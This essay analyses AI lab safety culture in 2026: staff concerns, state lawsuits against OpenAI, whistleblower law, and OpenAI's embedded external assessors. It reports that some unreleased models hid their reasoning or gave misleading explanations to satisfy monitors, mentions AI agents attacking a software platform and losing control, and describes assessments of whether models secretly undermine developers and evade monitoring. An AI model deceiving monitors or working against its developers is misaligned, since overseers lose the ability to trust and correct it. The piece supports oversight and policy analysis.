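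There is also no sign that the dismissals, or the letter about them, changed a release. OpenAI was still listening to some safety staff, since the week it announced the firings it had also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that its own researchers raised. It later signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other assessors, which is part of what the three had asked for, but Altman had already promised in September, before the firings, to embed evaluators.

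### Staff worries about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared they could not control their companies' unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

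Some of the employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The employees also debated whether to keep future models inside the companies. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety and felt that their leaders had become "out of touch with the severity of safety risks", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

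OpenAI told Axios that it had added safety requirements that might delay launches. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* points out that Anthropic had already done so once, when it delayed training. Both replies describe what the companies are willing to do, but neither addresses the claim that executives are out of touch, which would be hard to refute in a sentence.

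Axios had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, so it is unlikely to have relied on a few disgruntled people. But Anthropic alone has a little over 5,000 employees, and worried people are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter about danger. The report is therefore good evidence of serious disagreement but poor evidence of how common it is. An anonymous survey of everyone who works on the models would measure that directly.

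The report also doesn't show that the companies' internal channels failed. Some of the sources may have gone to a journalist because managers ignored them, and others may have been describing arguments that managers encouraged. No release had changed in response to the staff's warnings by the time Axios published. If the unreleased models stay unreleased, those warnings will be one possible reason among several, including cost.

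### Lawsuits about OpenAI's culture

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the Hugging Face attack on a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests.

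OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

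California and OpenAI also disagree about how open the company has been. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has briefed Attorney General Bonta's office several times.

California claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, which covers misleading statements to the public, and created a public nuisance. The state could win on both claims without proving anything about what employees felt able to say. Bonta's remark about culture is therefore an explanation of what went wrong that no court has tested, and OpenAI could have built a bad sandbox even with a sincere safety culture.

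California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends in a day reviewing its old records. A court could count violations in ways that give a much larger sum. But OpenAI probably has more to fear from the state's demands that it change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

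The case may also produce better evidence about OpenAI's culture. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could provide a fuller account of what happened. Internal messages might show, for example, who read the agents' message board in May and June, whether anyone asked to stop the tests, and who refused. OpenAI could keep much of this private by settling before trial. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, and OpenAI tells employees in its own policy that they are free to report to the attorney general.

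The figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself, so developers may learn to keep fewer records. Courts and regulators could reduce this risk by treating a company more leniently if it looks for incidents and reports them promptly.

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state also claims that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If Florida proves this, it will have shown that a warning reached the top of the company and did not change a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had not cut corners on the GPT-4o launch.

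### How to rate a company's reporting culture

The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index in which expert reviewers grade AI companies, partly on how they treat employees who raise concerns. For the late-2025 edition, the institute gathered publicly reported incidents at each company. The table lists the main ones.

| Company | What the institute recorded |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024; no known new incidents |
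| OpenAI | Earlier resignations and disputes over exit terms; no known new incidents |
| Google DeepMind | Earlier conflicts over dismissals; a former Google Cloud director alleged retaliation in a 2025 lawsuit |
| Meta | Earlier illegal confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses; the dispute with Wynn-Williams |
| xAI | Leaked documents about recording employees' faces to train Grok |
| Alibaba Cloud | Dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault in 2021 |
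| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No public record |

Few of these incidents concern the safety of an AI release. The former Google Cloud director said his supervisor had blacklisted him after he reported, among other things, that the supervisor was often drunk at work. Google had not responded to a request for comment. The Alibaba case involved sexual assault. Such cases show how a company treats people who complain, and an employee who saw one might decide not to report a dangerous model. But they are indirect evidence about whether a safety warning would reach the person who approves a launch.

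The record also depends on journalists, courts and employees willing to go public. The lack of recorded incidents at DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, could mean that their staff are content, that they are afraid to speak, or that foreign reporters have few sources there.

A period without scandals at a Western company is nearly as hard to interpret. Nothing reaches the press if managers deal well with the concerns staff raise, or if staff are too frightened to raise any. A company where staff speak up and managers ignore them may have the most scandals, even though its staff are less afraid than those who stay silent.

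A year without a public dispute is weak evidence that a company is open rather than fearful if most companies of both kinds have such years. As an invented example, suppose 90% of open companies and 80% of fearful ones have a quiet year. A quiet year should then raise the estimated chance that a company is open from 50% to only 53%.

OpenAI's recent history supports this caution. The institute found no new whistleblowing or retaliation incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic between its summer and late-2025 editions. Less than a year later, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers amid claims of fear, and Robinson had called its culture broken. The culture may have worsened in 2026, or the same problems may have existed earlier without being visible.

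Achiam's criticism of the subpoenas also came during that quiet period. The institute's record understandably omits it, because he was neither reporting misconduct nor claiming retaliation. But when an employee can criticise his company openly and keep his job, that is some of the best evidence of a healthy culture, and a list of scandals does not include such cases.

Ratings can also reward companies for publishing policies. One example of a healthy risk culture in the EU's Code of Practice is telling workers about a whistleblower policy every year, for instance by posting it on the company's website. OpenAI's website now has such a policy, but outsiders can't tell from it whether staff trust the hotline.

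A more useful rating would track concerns from start to finish. Suppose a company reported that staff had raised 60 safety concerns in a year, 50 had been answered within a month, nine had changed or delayed a release, and 55 of the people who raised them still worked there a year later. An assessor could check a sample of the files and survey staff anonymously about concerns they had kept to themselves. If staff described another 200 in the survey, the company would know that most concerns had never been raised.

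## Whistleblower law and outside assessors

Employees might raise concerns they now keep to themselves if the law limited how their employer could retaliate. Outside assessors might find the same problems without anyone reporting them, provided they can see the relevant records. Legislators in California, the European Union and Washington have worked on whistleblower protections, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside assessors access.

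### California's SB 53

California already protected employees who reported what they reasonably believed to be illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this was little use to the signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, because the risks they feared weren't illegal. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, partly closes this gap. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

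Any employee of these companies may report a breach of SB 53, but only "covered employees" may also report a danger that breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court could limit it to part of the safety team. An engineer may therefore not know whether the law protects her until after she has reported a danger.

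California's new AI safety law gives contractors no whistleblower protection, although developers often hire them for red-teaming and safety tests. Early drafts of the bill covered contractors and board members, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a "catastrophic risk". Under the definitions FindLaw publishes, that means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot that encouraged 100 people to harm themselves on different days would probably not qualify, nor would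 a cyberattack of any size that a person directed.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. The law doesn't explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even in an emergency. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI's own policy sets no deadline for answering safety concerns, so the monthly updates could make a practical difference. But SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an employee who reports anonymously.

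An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Under the statute, as published by FindLaw, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant temporary relief after considering whether the punishment might frighten her colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the judge can make the company pay her legal fees.

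California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, or about ten seconds of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026. A lawsuit could cost far more, although commentators disagree about how much. LawAI says an employee who wins would be entitled to damages, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that gaps in the law's remedies will lead to more litigation over what employees can recover.

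The burden of proof matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's protection for reports of danger might not have helped her, because the law does not count child safety as a catastrophic risk. To be protected, she would probably have needed reasonable cause to believe that the launch broke a law.

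### The European rules

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states implement through national law, protects many more people than SB 53. It covers contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff who learned of a breach through their work. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, and LawAI thinks this could discourage reports in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

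The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. Protection doesn't depend on a minimum number of deaths. A "breach" can also be conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without openly violating it. But the directive doesn't cover reports of dangers that no EU rule addresses, whereas California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report some such dangers.

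A worker can report internally or go straight to a public authority, such as the European Commission's AI Office. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects workers who go public as a last resort, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. An employer that punishes a worker who has reported a breach must prove that it had justified grounds. Each country sets its own penalties, so the deterrent varies.

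### The pending federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

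The Senate bill S. 1792 would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager. An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

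The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could also affect SB 53. It would require frontier developers to report incidents and submit to independent verification, but it would replace state safety laws for frontier AI, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the bill's authors is reworking it to override only weaker state laws.

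### When a launch test is cut short

Suppose a developer plans to try 3,000 prompts to see whether a new model will help someone make a biological weapon. A manager stops the test after 500 because the launch is on Friday. An engineer objects because the chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has fallen from 95% to 39%.

What she can report depends first on what the company has promised. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If the company promised in its framework to run all 3,000 attempts, stopping early would be a breach that any employee could report. She could also report the company if it falsely claimed in its launch documents that it had completed the test. But if it promised only "appropriate testing" in its framework, she would have no clear breach to report. The law therefore gives companies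 a reason to write vague frameworks.

Without a breach, she would be protected only if she were a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger. She knows that the shortened test left the company with less evidence of safety, but that doesn't prove such a danger, because the results might have been fine. Her case would be stronger if the first 500 attempts had produced several alarming answers.

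She could still use the anonymous internal channel, which requires only good faith. But LawAI points out that if the company worked out who she was and punished her, she would have no claim under this part of the law unless she also met the stricter "reasonable cause" standard. A contractor who had run the test would have no protection under SB 53.

She might have a better case if she worked in Dublin. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, so she could argue that stopping the test defeated the purpose of that duty. However, the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary and treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, so a shorter test isn't automatically a breach. The American bill would help her only if she could point to a danger the company had failed to address.

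Even a report from a well-protected whistleblower might not delay a launch, so an engineer's best chance of stopping one would still be to persuade someone inside the company. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make them change their behaviour.

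### Does protection lead people to report more?

The best evidence comes from workplace safety. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied employees' complaints to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. They used increases in state unemployment benefits to test the effect of retaliation costs, because losing a job does less financial damage when benefits are higher. Employees filed more complaints when benefits rose.

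This design is stronger than comparing companies with good and bad reporting policies. Employers don't set state benefits, so the result is less likely to reflect better managers attracting more honest reports. But states may raise benefits when working conditions are also changing. Another limitation is that the study measured complaints, and more complaints make a workplace safer only if someone fixes the hazards.

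Retaliation can cost employees much more in AI. Unemployment benefits pay at most a few hundred dollars a week in many states, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The study supports the idea that reducing the cost of retaliation encourages reports, but it can't be used to estimate how many more reports SB 53 will produce.

A small change in what someone expects to lose by reporting a fault can matter when the decision is close. The engineer in the earlier example stayed silent because her expected loss of 3 points exceeded her expected benefit of 2. If she expected a court to restore half of what she lost, her expected loss would fall to 1.5 and she would report the fault.

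Legal protection probably matters most after internal channels have failed. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, about three quarters of the people who received awards from its whistleblower programme had first raised their concerns internally. That figure covers only people whose information led to a successful case, but it suggests that many who go to a regulator would have accepted an answer from their employer.

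### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI tried embedded assessment on a small scale before it announced its full programme. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitored its own AI agents. They could see internal code and documents, talk to some technical staff and use OpenAI's computers on site. They found several weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers hadn't checked the repairs.

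OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what the company had removed. The pilot is still good evidence that inside access can reveal faults.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table describes their first assessments, using the terms quoted by thezvi and ITPro.

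| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Timing and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, test and training records, and monitoring records from that run | A broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
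| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover the right behaviour | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo will examine four claims that OpenAI would need to be true. The first two are that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that demanding tests do not make them do so. The other two are that models did not try to undermine their developers while employees were using them, and that any reasoning behind an attempt can be detected. If one claim is false, the others may partly make up for it. For example, if training had accidentally rewarded deception, strong tests might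 still expose it before employees used the model.

METR can choose its own searches and experiments within the training run it is studying, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may learn least about the models that haven't been through a launch review.

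Goodfire's role looks the most like ordinary contract work, as thezvi observes, because OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience. The work could still improve the models, since an engineer who finds the cause of a fault during training may be able to fix it before anyone builds a product on the model. But it is a weaker way to inform the public.

### What the assessors can't see

In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

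Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An engineer who thinks her test was cut short might therefore decide not to tell Apollo. Telling Apollo might also leave her without SB 53's protection, because the law doesn't list outside assessors among the people she can safely report to.

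Pre-approval can hide a problem even if the company isn't trying to. Suppose 200 people work on a release and five know about the shortened test. If OpenAI approves 20 at random, there is a 41% chance that they include at least one of the five. The assessor must then ask that person the right question. A search of the project's messages could find all five, which is why access to Slack matters so much.

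Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the published terms support much of its criticism. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor could conclude that a model behaves well without learning that managers had skipped a required test.

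Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, replied that the assessors get "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to talk to people OpenAI hasn't approved, and they can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something for Apollo, Apollo may publicly report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less often.

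Companies have good reasons to limit assessors' access. Charnock and colleagues warn that assessors who work with several developers might accidentally carry one company's secrets to another. Staff might also move frank conversations off Slack if outsiders could read everything. But Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce the security risks with escorts, on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of what each assessor opens. With these controls, an assessor could search messages about a particular release without getting a copy of the whole archive.

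OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard, but it could have described its terms using existing scales, such as Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access or the four levels of assurance that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Stating each assessor's level would have made the programme easier to compare with Altman's promise.

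More access also means more work for assessors. Investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days on site studying the Hugging Face attack and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong or left out key details. Assessors who receive every message at a company will need enough people and time to check their software's findings.

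### Anthropic's pledge

Altman was responding to Anthropic, which had just pledged to give independent embedded evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic's assessors will also be able to monitor the share of research compute that goes to safety. OpenAI's four assessments don't include that measurement, so Anthropic's programme could provide better evidence about safety budgets.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have named its assessors or published their terms. OpenAI's programme is narrower than Anthropic's pledge because it offers less than employee-level access, but outsiders can already see what each assessor is supposed to do and criticise the gaps. Until Anthropic publishes its terms, OpenAI will be easier to hold to its commitments. Anthropic's pledge will be stronger only if its contracts let assessors choose whom to interview, search internal messages and publish unfavourable findings.

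### Which release outcomes could change

Embedded assessors have the clearest way to strengthen safeguards because they can find a weakness while engineers are still working on the model, then test the fix and publish both results. METR and Redwood's pilot ended before the stage of testing a fix.

Transluce's planned second assessment could reveal more about release decisions, because OpenAI says it will share how test results influence them. Transluce could compare the tests required for each release with those that staff completed, and report how often managers approved a launch with required tests unfinished. If OpenAI then delayed a launch to finish a test, a dated record of Transluce's warning would help show that the programme had contributed to the delay.

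Whistleblower law could speed up detection and repair, because an employee may report a fault before it hurts anyone or the company admits it. SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. OpenAI took 84 days to report the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, but these deadlines probably wouldn't have applied, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

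The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports and covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so the public will not see most of them. The exemption protects trade secrets and employees' identities, but it makes the law's effects harder to study. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed.

Those totals could rise just because employees felt safer reporting problems (detection bias). The attorney general could make them easier to interpret by publishing how many reports arrived before a launch, how many led the company to change or delay it, and how many employees later complained of retaliation. If reports rose while retaliation complaints fell, protection would be a more likely explanation for the increase, especially if an assessor tested the models and found them behaving no worse.
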